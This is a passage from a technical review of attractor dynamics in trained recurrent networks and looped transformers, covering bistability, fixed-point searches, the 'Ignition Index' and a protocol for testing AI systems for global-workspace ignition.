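The weights are smallest as w approaches 1, where the unit becomes a line attractor. Qian and Pehlevan derive that in larger networks, whenever the delay is at least one time constant, the smallest weights likewise produce one persistent direction of activity, aligned with the output. They also show, under some simplifying assumptions, that gradient descent from small starting weights ends close to this solution. Ordinary networks may therefore tend to develop persistent activity because training favors small weights, rather than because the task requires it.

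If low activity matters more, the best solution resembles a chain. Each unit amplifies the signal and passes it to the next, so activity stays very small during the delay and becomes large only near the time of the output. With well-chosen input weights, a chain of N units has a total activity of about πτ/N. For 100 units and a delay of τ = 10, this is 0.31, compared with 27 for the best single unit. No network of N units can have a total activity below τ/N.

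This solution needs large weights, since every link has to amplify. Qian and Pehlevan estimate that the best chain length grows in proportion to λ^(−1/4), where λ is the penalty on weights relative to activity. λ would therefore have to fall by a factor of 16 for the best chain length to double. They do not expect this exact exponent to hold for other designs.

### Why low activity makes a memory fragile

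In the chain, a small disturbance early in the delay grows along with the signal. Write s(t) for the sensitivity of the final output to a small push at time t, with one entry per unit. Since the network is linear, a pulse of size 1 gives

s(t) · x(t) = 1

at every moment of the delay. If the activity x is small, the sensitivity s must be large. Adding this up over the delay gives a limit that no linear network can beat:

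(total activity) × (total squared sensitivity) ≥ τ²

Noise in the units adds output variance proportional to the total squared sensitivity. For a delay of 10, the 100-unit chain has a total squared sensitivity of at least 318, while the single unit with w = 0.95 has 6.3. If noise alone would scatter a unit by about 0.01 in one time constant, the chain's output scatters by at least 0.18 around the correct value of 1, and the single unit's by 0.025.

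To see whether the trade-off holds beyond linear networks, Qian and Pehlevan trained tanh networks to store a stimulus of +1 or −1 and output it during a fixed window after the delay. They penalised both weights and activity and averaged over five networks at each setting. When the weight penalty was large, the networks stored the sign in two stable fixed points. Below a critical weight penalty, the stable fixed points disappeared, and the networks produced a burst of activity timed to the output window. The networks with the lowest activity were the most sensitive to noise.

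The same task can therefore produce a bistable network or one without stable fixed points, depending on what else the training penalises. But the delay was always the same, so the network never had to hold the memory for longer than that.

In another experiment, 20 networks at each setting learned to reproduce a one-number summary of activity from mice's premotor cortex during a delayed movement. Networks trained with a strong penalty on either weights or activity poorly predicted the response period, which the researchers had left out of training. Networks trained with noise and an intermediate balance of the two penalties matched the mouse data best. Networks needed the noise to keep their choice when the signal to move came late or not at all.

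### Delay length and learning rate

The length of the delay and the learning rate can also change the mechanism. In *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025) trained more than 35,000 networks, most of them to answer left or right after a delay, depending on a 30-millisecond cue. The answer lasted 50 milliseconds, and the units had a time constant of 10 milliseconds.

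Training produced two kinds of solution. In one, the state passed through a slow region, or ghost, and left it when the answer was due. In the other, the state followed a limit cycle, a closed loop that it repeats indefinitely, and reached the part of the loop that produces the answer at the right time. Slow regions were more common with short delays and small learning rates, and limit cycles with longer delays. Training failed with still longer delays or higher learning rates. When the networks also had to return their output to zero after the answer, those that learned the task used only limit cycles.

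In a smaller network trained on a simpler delay task, the mechanism changed during training. The network first developed a line of slow points, which bent into a curve and finally became a limit cycle.

Kurtkaya and colleagues explain the pattern with two models that each have one adjustable number, r. The first is the ghost equation

dx/dt = x² + r

In the first model, a state that starts at 0 reaches infinity after a time of π/(2√r), and reaching infinity counts as the answer, so a delay of T requires r = π²/(4T²). In the second model, the state goes round a circle r times per time constant and gives the answer during the second half of each turn, so a delay of T requires r = 1/(2T).

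In both models, if r is too small, the answer comes after the trial has ended. The error is then flat, so the gradient is zero and training stops. The largest safe learning rate is the distance from the correct r to this flat region, divided by the slope of the error next to the correct value. If the answer period is as long as the delay, this gives 3π⁴/(32T⁴) for the ghost and 1/(24T²) for the cycle:

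| Delay T, in time constants | Largest safe rate, ghost | Largest safe rate, limit cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.015 | 0.0017 |
| 15 | 0.00018 | 0.00019 |
| 50 | 0.0000015 | 0.000017 |

For delays beyond about 15 time constants, the limit cycle tolerates larger training steps. In the full-size networks, the highest workable learning rate scaled roughly as the delay to the power of −2.4, so doubling the delay cut it by a factor of about 5. When the output had to return to zero, the exponent was −1.57 and the factor was about 3.

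These figures do not show how many of the networks were bistable. The researchers kept running each network after the trial and classified it as a limit cycle if its firing rates varied by more than a set amount, and as a slow-point solution otherwise. A bistable network would be counted as a slow-point solution, along with line attractors and ghosts. The task also gave no signal at the end of the delay, so the networks had to time the delay as well as store the cue. A network whose state has stopped changing cannot measure time, so this task favours solutions whose state keeps changing.

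### Task difficulty and network size

In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) measured how much networks trained on the same task differ. They trained 3,400 networks on four tasks: the flip-flop, generating sine waves, comparing two pulses separated by a delay, and tracking a position from speed and direction. Each condition had 50 networks, usually of 128 units, with different random starting weights. Training stopped soon after a network reached a fixed error, so the networks in each condition performed about equally well.

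To compare the dynamics of two networks, the researchers fitted each with a linear rule that predicts its activity one step ahead from its recent history. They then rotated one rule to match the other as closely as possible and measured the remaining distance between them. They compared weights after renumbering the units for the best match. To compare behaviour, they doubled the length of the trial or delay and measured how widely the networks' errors varied.

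| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Errors on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| Training that changes the network's internal activity more | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Larger network | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Penalty that favours sparse or low-rank weights | More alike | More alike | More alike |

Huang and colleagues made tasks harder by adding input and output channels, lengthening the delay, or requiring a second output. They also compared networks of 64, 128 and 256 units while holding constant how strongly training changed the internal activity. They confirmed the effect of size on the flip-flop task with networks of 32 to 512 units.

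A small network trained to detect a faint stimulus would have few units and an easy task, so its mechanism may depend heavily on its random initialization. Making the task harder would reduce this variation but could also change the mechanism. When the pulse-comparison networks had to output the size of the difference as well as its sign, they developed additional line attractors.

The distances cannot show whether the networks have the same attractors, because two bistable networks may be far apart if one settles more slowly. The scale also depends on the comparison settings, so distances measured on different tasks are not comparable.

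### Starting weights with several stable states

*Warming up recurrent neural networks to maximise reachable multistability greatly improves learning* proposes preparing a network before training so that it can reach as many stable states as possible. A network prepared this way does not have to cross a bifurcation during training before it can hold a bit.

If a network already had several attractors before training, finding them afterwards is weak evidence that the task produced them. Running the same search on the untrained network controls for this. Qian and Pehlevan's ordinary networks with g = 0.01 and 0.5 started with a single attractor, so training must have produced their final structures.

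### How many networks to train

If a single network is bistable, other networks trained in the same way may not be. Suppose a fraction f of training runs gives some other mechanism. The probability that n independent runs all turn out bistable is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the largest f that the results leave plausible:

| Networks trained, all bistable | Largest plausible share with another mechanism |
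|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |

Ten networks can show that a structure is common but not that it is universal. The calculation also applies only to the training procedure that produced the networks. For Qian and Pehlevan's 40 ordinary networks, the same formula gives an upper limit of about 7 per cent on the share of ordinary runs that solve the context task in another way, but changing the error measure produced another solution at the first attempt. It is therefore worth varying the scale of the starting weights, the learning rate and the penalties as well as the random seed, and reporting results separately for each setting.

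The networks should then be tested on delays several times longer than those used in training. In Kurtkaya and colleagues' study, the two mechanisms produced equivalent answers within the trial and differed only afterwards. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) sorted 400 networks by type of solution, which included how they behaved outside the training range. Their activity within that range only partly predicted the type.

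A report should give the share of networks with the bistable structure, how many networks failed to learn the task, and how many had an incomplete fixed-point search. For example, of 30 networks, 26 might learn the task, of which 19 have two attractors and a saddle, 4 have one attractor and 3 have a limit cycle. The share of bistable networks is then 73 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 54 to 86. Leaving out the 7 that solved the task differently would raise the share to 100 per cent.

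### What finding no second attractor proves

If even one network performs a task well with only one attractor, the task, as tested, does not require bistability. Bistable solutions could still be common, since the next 20 networks might all have two attractors. Even if every ordinary network were bistable, the task might not require bistability, as the flip-flop alternatives show for stable fixed points.

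For a tanh network, the search itself may also have missed an attractor. Running the network from each of its memory states, with the input held constant for much longer than any trial, helps to separate the possibilities:

- If both runs end in the same resting state, the memory was temporary. The network solved the task for the delays it was given, and may fail at longer ones.
- If they end in two different resting states, the network is bistable and the search missed at least one of them.
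- If they settle into two different rhythms, the network has two stable patterns of activity that a search for fixed points cannot find.

A network that has to keep either of two answers indefinitely, under the same input and despite small disturbances, must have at least two attractors, because otherwise both memories would end up in the same one. These attractors do not have to be fixed points. Finding no bistability in a network trained with a short, fixed delay is therefore weak evidence about what it would learn from long, unpredictable delays.

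## Testing AI systems for ignition-like dynamics

Fixed-point analysis requires a system that repeatedly applies one update rule to its own state. Gated recurrent networks do this at every time step, so the procedure applies to them directly. It also applies to an agent, a program that chooses actions in an environment, if a recurrent network connects its perception to its actions. The experimenter then has to hold the surroundings constant as well as the input, because feedback through the surroundings can also create two stable states. For example, a robot that turns towards the nearest lamp and keeps facing it can end up facing either lamp in a room with two, even if its network has no memory.

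Most chatbots are transformers. A transformer passes a text through a stack of layers, and an operation called attention lets each word's representation draw on those of earlier words. Each layer has its own weights and acts once per pass, so no update repeats within a pass. The updates repeat only when the model adds a new word and processes the text again.

| System | State | What to hold constant | Can it have two stable states? |
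|---|---|---|---|
| Gated recurrent network | Unit activations | Background input | Yes |
| Agent with a recurrent core | Activations of the core | What the agent observes | Yes |
| Looped transformer | Representations of all the words | The text | Yes |
| State-space model such as Mamba | Memory of each layer | The current word | Only if it takes its own output as input |
| Standard transformer | The text itself | Any outside input | Only through the text it writes |

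### Why a state-space model settles to one state

A state-space model replaces attention with a running memory in each layer. In Mamba, the best-known example, each number h in a layer's memory follows a rule of the form

h_next = a h + b u

where u is the layer's input. The layer computes a and b from its recent inputs but not from h, and a always lies between 0 and 1. If the input stays the same, so do a and b, and after t steps

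h_t = aᵗ h_0 + (1 − aᵗ) b u / (1 − a)

The influence of the starting value h_0 shrinks over time, but with a = 0.9999, 37 per cent of it remains after 10,000 steps. A state-space model can therefore hold information for a very long time, even though each layer has only one resting state for each input.

The argument extends to the whole stack. Suppose two copies of the model receive the same held word but start from different memories. The first layer's memories converge, so its outputs, which are the second layer's inputs, converge too. In the second layer, the difference d between the two copies follows d_next = a d + e, where e comes from the remaining difference between their inputs. If a is at most 0.99 and e stays below 0.001, d ends up below 0.1, and as e shrinks to zero, so does d. The same reasoning applies to each higher layer.

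The model's output can still depend steeply on its input, because the layers contain nonlinear functions. But a switch requires the memory to affect its own input, which happens when the model generates text. For example, suppose a memory value h updates by the rule h_next = 0.9h + 0.1u, and the model writes "yes" (u = 1) when h is positive and "no" (u = −1) when it is negative. If each word the model writes becomes its next input, h rises from 0.2 to 0.28, then 0.352, and approaches 1, while a start at −0.2 leads to −1. The model and its text together are therefore bistable. If the experimenter instead supplies the same words in every run, all starting values converge to the same state.

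### Transformers that loop over a fixed text

A looped transformer applies the same block of layers several times before it produces a word. The text stays constant during the loop, as a fixed-point search requires. *Solve the Loop* (2026) therefore treats the looped model as a fixed-point calculation that stops early.

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four looped language models on 256 mathematics problems and treated each model's state after 128 loops as an approximate fixed point. Huginn, Parcae and a version of Llama with a loop added approached it quickly, while Ouro kept drifting.

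At a fixed point, each layer still changes the state, but the last layer returns it to its value at the start of the loop. The state therefore has a separate fixed value after each layer. A search for fixed points has to compare states at the same place in the loop, or it will mistake a model at a fixed point for an oscillating one.

Blayney and colleagues traced much of the difference in stability to input injection, which feeds the original text back into the state at every loop. In untrained 12-layer models, most designs settled with input injection and none did without it. Ouro has no input injection. Blayney and colleagues also found an untrained design whose states grew without limit while pointing in nearly the same direction, so a measure based on angles wrongly indicated convergence, which the speed function q would not have done.

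Part of their explanation is that the linear part of a state-space model's update has to shrink the state for the model to settle. Its largest scaling factor was between 0.24 and 0.52 in the trained models they measured, although they caution that the linear analysis does not hold for Huginn. A looped transformer's update also has a nonlinear part, so this condition does not rule out a second resting state.

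Stability at the fixed point a model reaches does not rule out a second attractor. For example, the one-unit switch with full-length steps contracts strongly at both of its stable states. *Solve the Loop* reports that the update generally contracted small differences near its fixed points, but notes that this is a local property that training does not guarantee. Looking for a second attractor requires starting the loop from many different states, which is easy in Huginn because it already starts from random numbers.

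Some designs rule out bistability. *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2026) proposes a model built as a contraction, in which every update brings any two states closer together, so the model can have only one resting state.

Some looped models depend on having more than one attractor. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) describes Equilibrium Reasoners, which learn attractors corresponding to valid solutions and start from several states to explore their basins. The paper also notes that some looped models oscillate. A model can be useful without settling. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026) includes a trained model that performs its task after a set number of loops without reaching a fixed point.

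Input injection also affects how much a stable model can retain about the text. If the text enters only as the starting state and every starting state converges to the same fixed point, the model "forgets" the text, as *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) describes it. With two attractors, the model could retain one bit, which records the basin the text put it in.

### Rival states in a Sudoku solver

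Among these systems, the hierarchical reasoning model is the strongest candidate for bistability. It is a network that solves puzzles by repeatedly updating an internal state while the puzzle stays fixed. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, examined a version that solved 55 per cent of a set of very hard Sudokus. The average error fell smoothly with each update, but the error on individual puzzles usually stayed flat and then dropped abruptly to zero. On other puzzles the state settled at a wrong answer.

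For one puzzle, Ren and Liu started the model from many states on a plane through its state space. Two points on the plane attracted nearby states, one with the correct answer and one with a wrong answer, and a clear line separated the two regions. The model solved the puzzle in one or two updates when it started on the correct side, but otherwise stayed near the wrong answer for many updates or permanently.

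This resembles two basins divided by a separatrix, but the wrong point may not be an attractor. The updates are deterministic, so a state that enters an attractor's basin can't leave it. Starts that lingered near the wrong answer and then escaped were never in a basin of attraction there, and for them the point acted more like a ghost or a saddle. The starts that never escaped are better evidence of an attractor. Eigenvalues at the wrong point and much longer runs would help determine whether it is one.

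Further experiments support the idea that the outcome depends on where the state happens to settle. When Ren and Liu renamed the digits to make several versions of each puzzle and took a majority vote over the model's answers, accuracy rose from 55 to 73 per cent. Adding two other changes raised it to 96.9 per cent. One of these changes, training on partly solved puzzles, also fixed a failure on very easy ones. On puzzles with a single row missing, the original model often found the answer and then moved away from it, and it stayed stable only about 75 per cent of the time.

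Even a confirmed pair of attractors here would resemble a choice between left and right more than ignition, because both states represent complete answers and neither is a resting state that corresponds to no stimulus. The puzzle also stays present throughout, so the experiment cannot show whether either state would persist without it. *Flow Reasoning Models* (2026) calls stable wrong answers in a related kind of model spurious fixed points. It also describes holding everything else constant as a way of viewing that model, since the other variables change along with the model's state during normal use.

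### Attractors when the input keeps changing

A network that receives a new word or image at every step may never settle into a fixed state. Ceni (2021), in *Interpreting multi-stable behaviour in input-driven recurrent neural networks*, argues that the usual assumption of zero or tightly restricted input is unrealistic for real tasks. Holding the input constant shows what the network would do during a pause. When the input changes over time, the idea of a fixed point has to be extended.

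If the input repeats, one full period can count as a single update. Take the one-unit switch in discrete time with an input that alternates between +0.3 and −0.3:

x_next = 2 tanh(x) + u

The state settles into one of two stable cycles, alternating either between 2.157 and 1.647 or between −1.647 and −2.157. Each cycle corresponds to a fixed point of the two-step update. With inputs of +3 and −3, every starting state leads to the same cycle, between 1.28 and −1.28.

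The experimenter can test an input that does not repeat by running copies of the network through the same sequence from different starting states. If all the copies converge to the same trajectory, the network has one stable response to that sequence. Ceni's echo index counts the stable responses, so it is 2 for the switch with the weak alternating input and 1 with the strong one. He proves that a strong enough input leaves only one response, and that some input signals allow several.

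A network that is bistable without input may have only one response during its task. A fairer test for ignition is to record the inputs that normally follow a stimulus and replay them to two copies of the network, one starting from the network's state at the end of a hit trial and the other from its state at the end of a miss trial. If the copies still differ long after the stimulus, the difference can persist under ordinary input.

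### Large states and growing texts

A looped transformer has a state for every word. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) includes in Huginn's state both the words' representations and the stored values that attention uses. With 1,000 words and 4,000 numbers per word, the representations alone would contain 4 million numbers, and their Jacobian would have 16 trillion entries and take up about 64 terabytes. Software can calculate how the update changes a displacement in one chosen direction without storing the Jacobian, which is enough to minimise q and estimate the largest eigenvalues. Bisection can also still find a point on the separatrix, because it only requires running the model.

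Words in Huginn also settle at different times, and later words can settle before earlier ones. The number of loops a word needs is only weakly related to its position (a correlation of 0.14). The paper counts a word as settled once its representation changes by less than 2 per cent per loop, which is a loose criterion for a fixed point. If each change is λ times the previous one, the remaining changes add up to λ/(1 − λ) times the most recent one. After a change of 2 per cent, the state can still move by up to 2 per cent if λ is 0.5, 18 per cent if it is 0.9 and 198 per cent if it is 0.99.

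The state of a model that writes text grows with every word, so it can never return to exactly the same state. Researchers can instead study a summary of that state. According to *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026), recent studies of written reasoning measure how often a model revisits a kind of reasoning state or stays in it. These measures may show that a model is stuck, but not how it would respond to a small disturbance.

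An agent's written record can also look like an attractor, because a sentence such as "I saw the light" will still be there 1,000 words later. An experimenter can test for a stable state by changing the sentence and checking whether the model's later behaviour returns to what it was before the edit. If the behaviour follows the edited record instead, the record is acting as an input.

### The Ignition Index

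Rahbar (2026), in *The Ignition Index*, proposes a measure for language models that does not require finding fixed points. He tested 12 models from five families on seven language tasks, such as distinguishing grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. He varied the strength of the signal by masking the input's words in six steps, from none to all. At each layer he trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the correct answer from the model's internal state. He then fitted an S-shaped curve to the probe's accuracy across layers. The index is the steepness β of this curve, and the middle 80 per cent of the rise takes 4.39/β layers.

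| Model type | Mean index | Mean without fits at the upper limit of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformers | 130.0 | 77.2 |
| Huginn, measured across depth | 111.0 | 56.8 |
| Mamba | 68.7 | 36.4 |

As a control, Rahbar shuffled the correct answers in 11 of the models before training the probes. This lowered the mean index from 113.1 to 11.8, so the index depends on real information in the models. He interprets the gap between transformers and Mamba as a sign that attention broadcasts information in the way global workspace theory requires.

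The gap between transformers and Mamba is less clear for individual models. The smaller Mamba model scored 111.5, with a confidence interval from 29 to 204, which is higher than two of the nine standard transformers. Averaging the scores by model gives about 149 for transformers and 95 for Mamba, a gap of 57 per cent. Rahbar averages every fit instead and gets 89 per cent. Three of his four advance predictions also failed as stated, including the prediction that stronger signals would give steeper curves.

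Very high index values are hard to interpret because the probes are a whole layer apart. By the formula, an index of 130 means that the rise takes about 0.03 of a layer. Indices of 20 and 300 both describe accuracy that jumps between neighbouring layers, so they are indistinguishable in these data. About 23 per cent of the fits reached the limit of 300, mostly when the signal was so weak that probe accuracy was close to chance.

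The index measures how steeply accuracy rises through the layers, not bistability. A standard transformer applies each layer once, and each layer is a different function, so the accuracy curve can't show whether the same input allows two resting states. Averaging over sentences can also hide abrupt changes. Suppose the answer appears abruptly in every sentence but at a different layer in each, spread evenly from the 5th to the 15th. Average accuracy then rises in a straight line, and the index is low even though every sentence has a jump.

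Rahbar's measurement across Huginn's loops comes closer, because the same block acts repeatedly on the same text. The index there was 234.8, about twice the value across depth. But a system with one attractor can produce an equally steep curve. If each loop removes 80 per cent of the distance to the resting state, only 4 per cent is left after two loops. Testing for two states would require running the loop from many starting states for each sentence and checking whether the final states form two groups.

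Rahbar describes the result as a structural analogue of ignition and says the index does not measure consciousness. He lists the lack of recurrence over time in standard transformers as a limitation.

### Removing parts of an artificial workspace

Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, built the workspace into the network. His agents moved through a small simulated room and had a gated recurrent network of 64 units. One version also had a workspace of four slots, each holding 16 numbers, which fed the part that chose actions. An agent saw two brief cues, remembered both through a delay and reported them one after the other. In the version with the workspace, the cues reached the rest of the network only through it.

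Phua trained 20 agents from different random starting points and then reduced the number of slots:

| Slots | Both reports correct | Steepest rise in workspace activity |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.5% | 0.15 |
| 2 | 28.1% | 0.06 |
| 0 | 0% | 0 |

In a separate test with five agents, Phua tried to decode a stimulus from an agent's internal state while the agent could not report. Decoding worked about equally well with one, two, three or four slots and failed with no slots. Phua calls this discontinuity analogous to ignition, but only in a loose sense, since it is a difference between a few slot settings.

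These results show that the agents depended on the workspace, which is not surprising, since the cues had no other route and removing the last slot blocked them. They do not show a threshold in stimulus strength. Ignition is an all-or-none response to gradually stronger stimuli in an intact network, whereas Phua changed the number of slots.

His measure of ignition sharpness is the steepest rise in the workspace's total activity over time. Writing a cue into an empty slot in one step produces a steep rise whether or not the slot has two stable states, and a workspace without slots has no activity to rise. The measure therefore doesn't test for bistability.

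The broadcast index has a similar problem. It fell from 0.66 with four slots to 0.03 with two, and the number of slots alone accounts for nearly all of this drop, which Phua interprets as reduced sharing of information. The formula measures how evenly each slot's similarity is spread over the other slots. It gives 1 − 3 × (1/3)² = 0.667 for four equally similar slots and 1 − 1² = 0 for two.

Another of Phua's experiments suggests that the slots are not strong switches. He added random noise to them just before the agent used their contents. Noise at about 4 per cent of the signal's size lowered accuracy on the reports from 100 to 75 per cent. A switch with well-separated attractors would pull the state back after such a disturbance, but that takes time, and here the noise affected the reports immediately. Letting the network run for a few steps between the noise and the report would be a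 better test.

In another version of the agent, a separate module monitored the workspace and produced a confidence rating. Removing this module left accuracy at about 88 per cent, but the ratings no longer distinguished correct answers from wrong ones. An agent that reports correctly can therefore lack other abilities that are important in theories of consciousness. Phua states that his agents are not conscious.

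### Finding the part that broadcasts

Ignition requires information to spread. *A Control-Theoretic Formulation of Global Workspace Theory* (Kanai, 2026) presents a method for identifying the group of units that receives activity from the rest of a network, transforms it and sends it back. The method calculates which internal states the rest of the network can produce in the group, and which of those states affect the rest of the network in return. Only activity patterns that meet both conditions count towards the group's score.

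A two-unit example shows why the two calculations have to be combined. Suppose unit A receives input from everywhere and unit B sends output everywhere, but A has no connection to B. The group receives and sends widely, but nothing passes through it, so the combined measure is zero. If A instead passes half of its activity to B, an input of 1 to A leads to an output of 0.5 from B two steps later.

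Kanai measures four properties of a group of units: how strongly it could pass activity on, how well its input matches its output, how many independent patterns it handles, and how many sources and targets it connects. In a simulated network of 64 units, these measures distinguished four units he had designed as a workspace from groups that only received, groups that only sent, and a densely connected hub that could pass on little more than one pattern. He also applied the method to brain recordings from four macaques. Deep anaesthesia increased the potential strength of transmission but reduced the match between input and output.

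In its basic form, the method uses a linear model, which has no threshold and cannot be bistable. The Jacobian at a fixed point can serve as this linear model, so one can calculate the four quantities at a network's low state and again at its high state. Ignition should at least make the workspace connect more sources and targets at the high state than at the low state. Kanai also describes a nonlinear extension that measures responses to disturbances of different sizes.

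### What two stable states would prove

The two-unit flip-flop network that Dabholkar and Barak analysed is bistable, but it has no specialised parts that need to share information. So bistability isn't sufficient for ignition, let alone for conscious access.

Whether bistability is necessary is also in dispute. A system with one resting state could still qualify if conscious perception is a path through state space, as Baria and colleagues argue, or if ignition is temporary, as in Dehaene and Changeux's simulation.

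One reply is that bistability matters only in combination with other properties. Butlin, Long and colleagues proposed in 2023 a list of indicator properties, features that scientific theories of consciousness treat as important and that researchers can look for in AI systems. Four of them come from global workspace theory:

- several specialised systems that can work in parallel
- a workspace of limited capacity, which forces a selection among them
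- global broadcast, so that all the specialised systems can use what is in the workspace
- attention that depends on the system's current state, so that it can consult the specialised systems one after another

The two-unit network has none of these. In a network that does, two stable states separated by a threshold would be evidence about how information enters the workspace, and a graded response would show that it enters by degrees.

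Combining a test of bistability with a test of broadcast matters because bistability alone may be weak evidence of a workspace. Suppose that, after training on a memory task, every network with a workspace is bistable, but so are nine in ten networks without one. Finding two stable states would then raise the odds of a workspace by a factor of only 1/0.9, or about 1.1. If every network with a workspace passes a test of broadcast, but only one in ten without one does, a pass raises the odds tenfold.

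A drawback of this reply is that ignition is not one of the four indicators, so a system could satisfy all of them with a graded response. Someone who relies on the list therefore has little reason to count the absence of bistability against an AI system, whereas someone who accepts Dehaene's version of the theory, in which ignition is how access happens, has a strong reason to do so. Researchers should state which version they are testing before they run the experiment.

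### A protocol

The following steps combine the earlier checklist for ignition with the requirements of AI systems.

1. Choose the system. A good candidate is an agent with a recurrent core and separate modules for vision, hearing and action, connected through a narrow shared channel. Train about 20 copies to detect faint stimuli and report them after a delay of unpredictable length, with some noise in the units. Keep the untrained copies for comparison.

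2. Choose the input to hold. This should be the input on trials without a stimulus, such as an empty scene with no sound. Also record several stretches of the changing input that normally follows a stimulus, for the replay test.

3. Present stimuli near the threshold. Adjust their strength until the agent detects about half of them, then run many trials with noise that itself forms one cluster. Check whether the late activity of the whole network forms two clusters, and whether they match the agent's reports.

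4. Search for fixed points with the input held. Start from states recorded on hits, on misses and in between, and run the network for much longer than a trial to catch rhythms and slow drift. The pattern to look for is a resting state, an active state and a saddle whose unstable direction acts within the time of a trial. Repeat the search on the untrained copies.

5. Test the threshold. For each near-threshold trial, take the state at the end of the stimulus and run the network from there without noise. If the separatrix decides what the agent perceives, the attractor that this run reaches should predict the agent's report on nearly every trial. Small pushes across the boundary should then turn misses into hits.

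6. Test the spread. See whether each module carries the stimulus after a hit but not after a miss, and whether cutting the shared channel abolishes this difference. For capacity, present a faint light and a faint sound together. If the agent detects each half of the time and the two do not compete, it should detect both on about 100 of 400 trials, give or take 9. A workspace with room for one item should give far fewer.

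In a looped transformer, the text serves as the held input, and partly masked words can serve as faint stimuli. The loop has to start from many different states. If the model restarts the loop for each word, a high state cannot last beyond that word's loop unless something else carries it over, so persistence needs a separate test over several words.

Several results would count against ignition in the sense of a bistable switch. The clearest would be that the network performs the task, its late activity forms one cluster whose average rises smoothly with stimulus strength, and both the search and the long runs find a single attractor. A network with two attractors would also fail the test if the active one changed activity only in the module that stores the answer, or if the agent still reported the stimulus normally with the shared channel cut. If the untrained copies had the same two states,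 training on the task would not explain them.

A failed search for a second attractor is much weaker evidence against bistability in a model with millions of state variables than in a small network, because the sampled starting states could easily miss a second basin. Late activity on near-threshold trials is then a better guide. If it forms two clusters that persist through the replayed input, the search has probably missed an attractor, and the next runs should start from states taken from each cluster.
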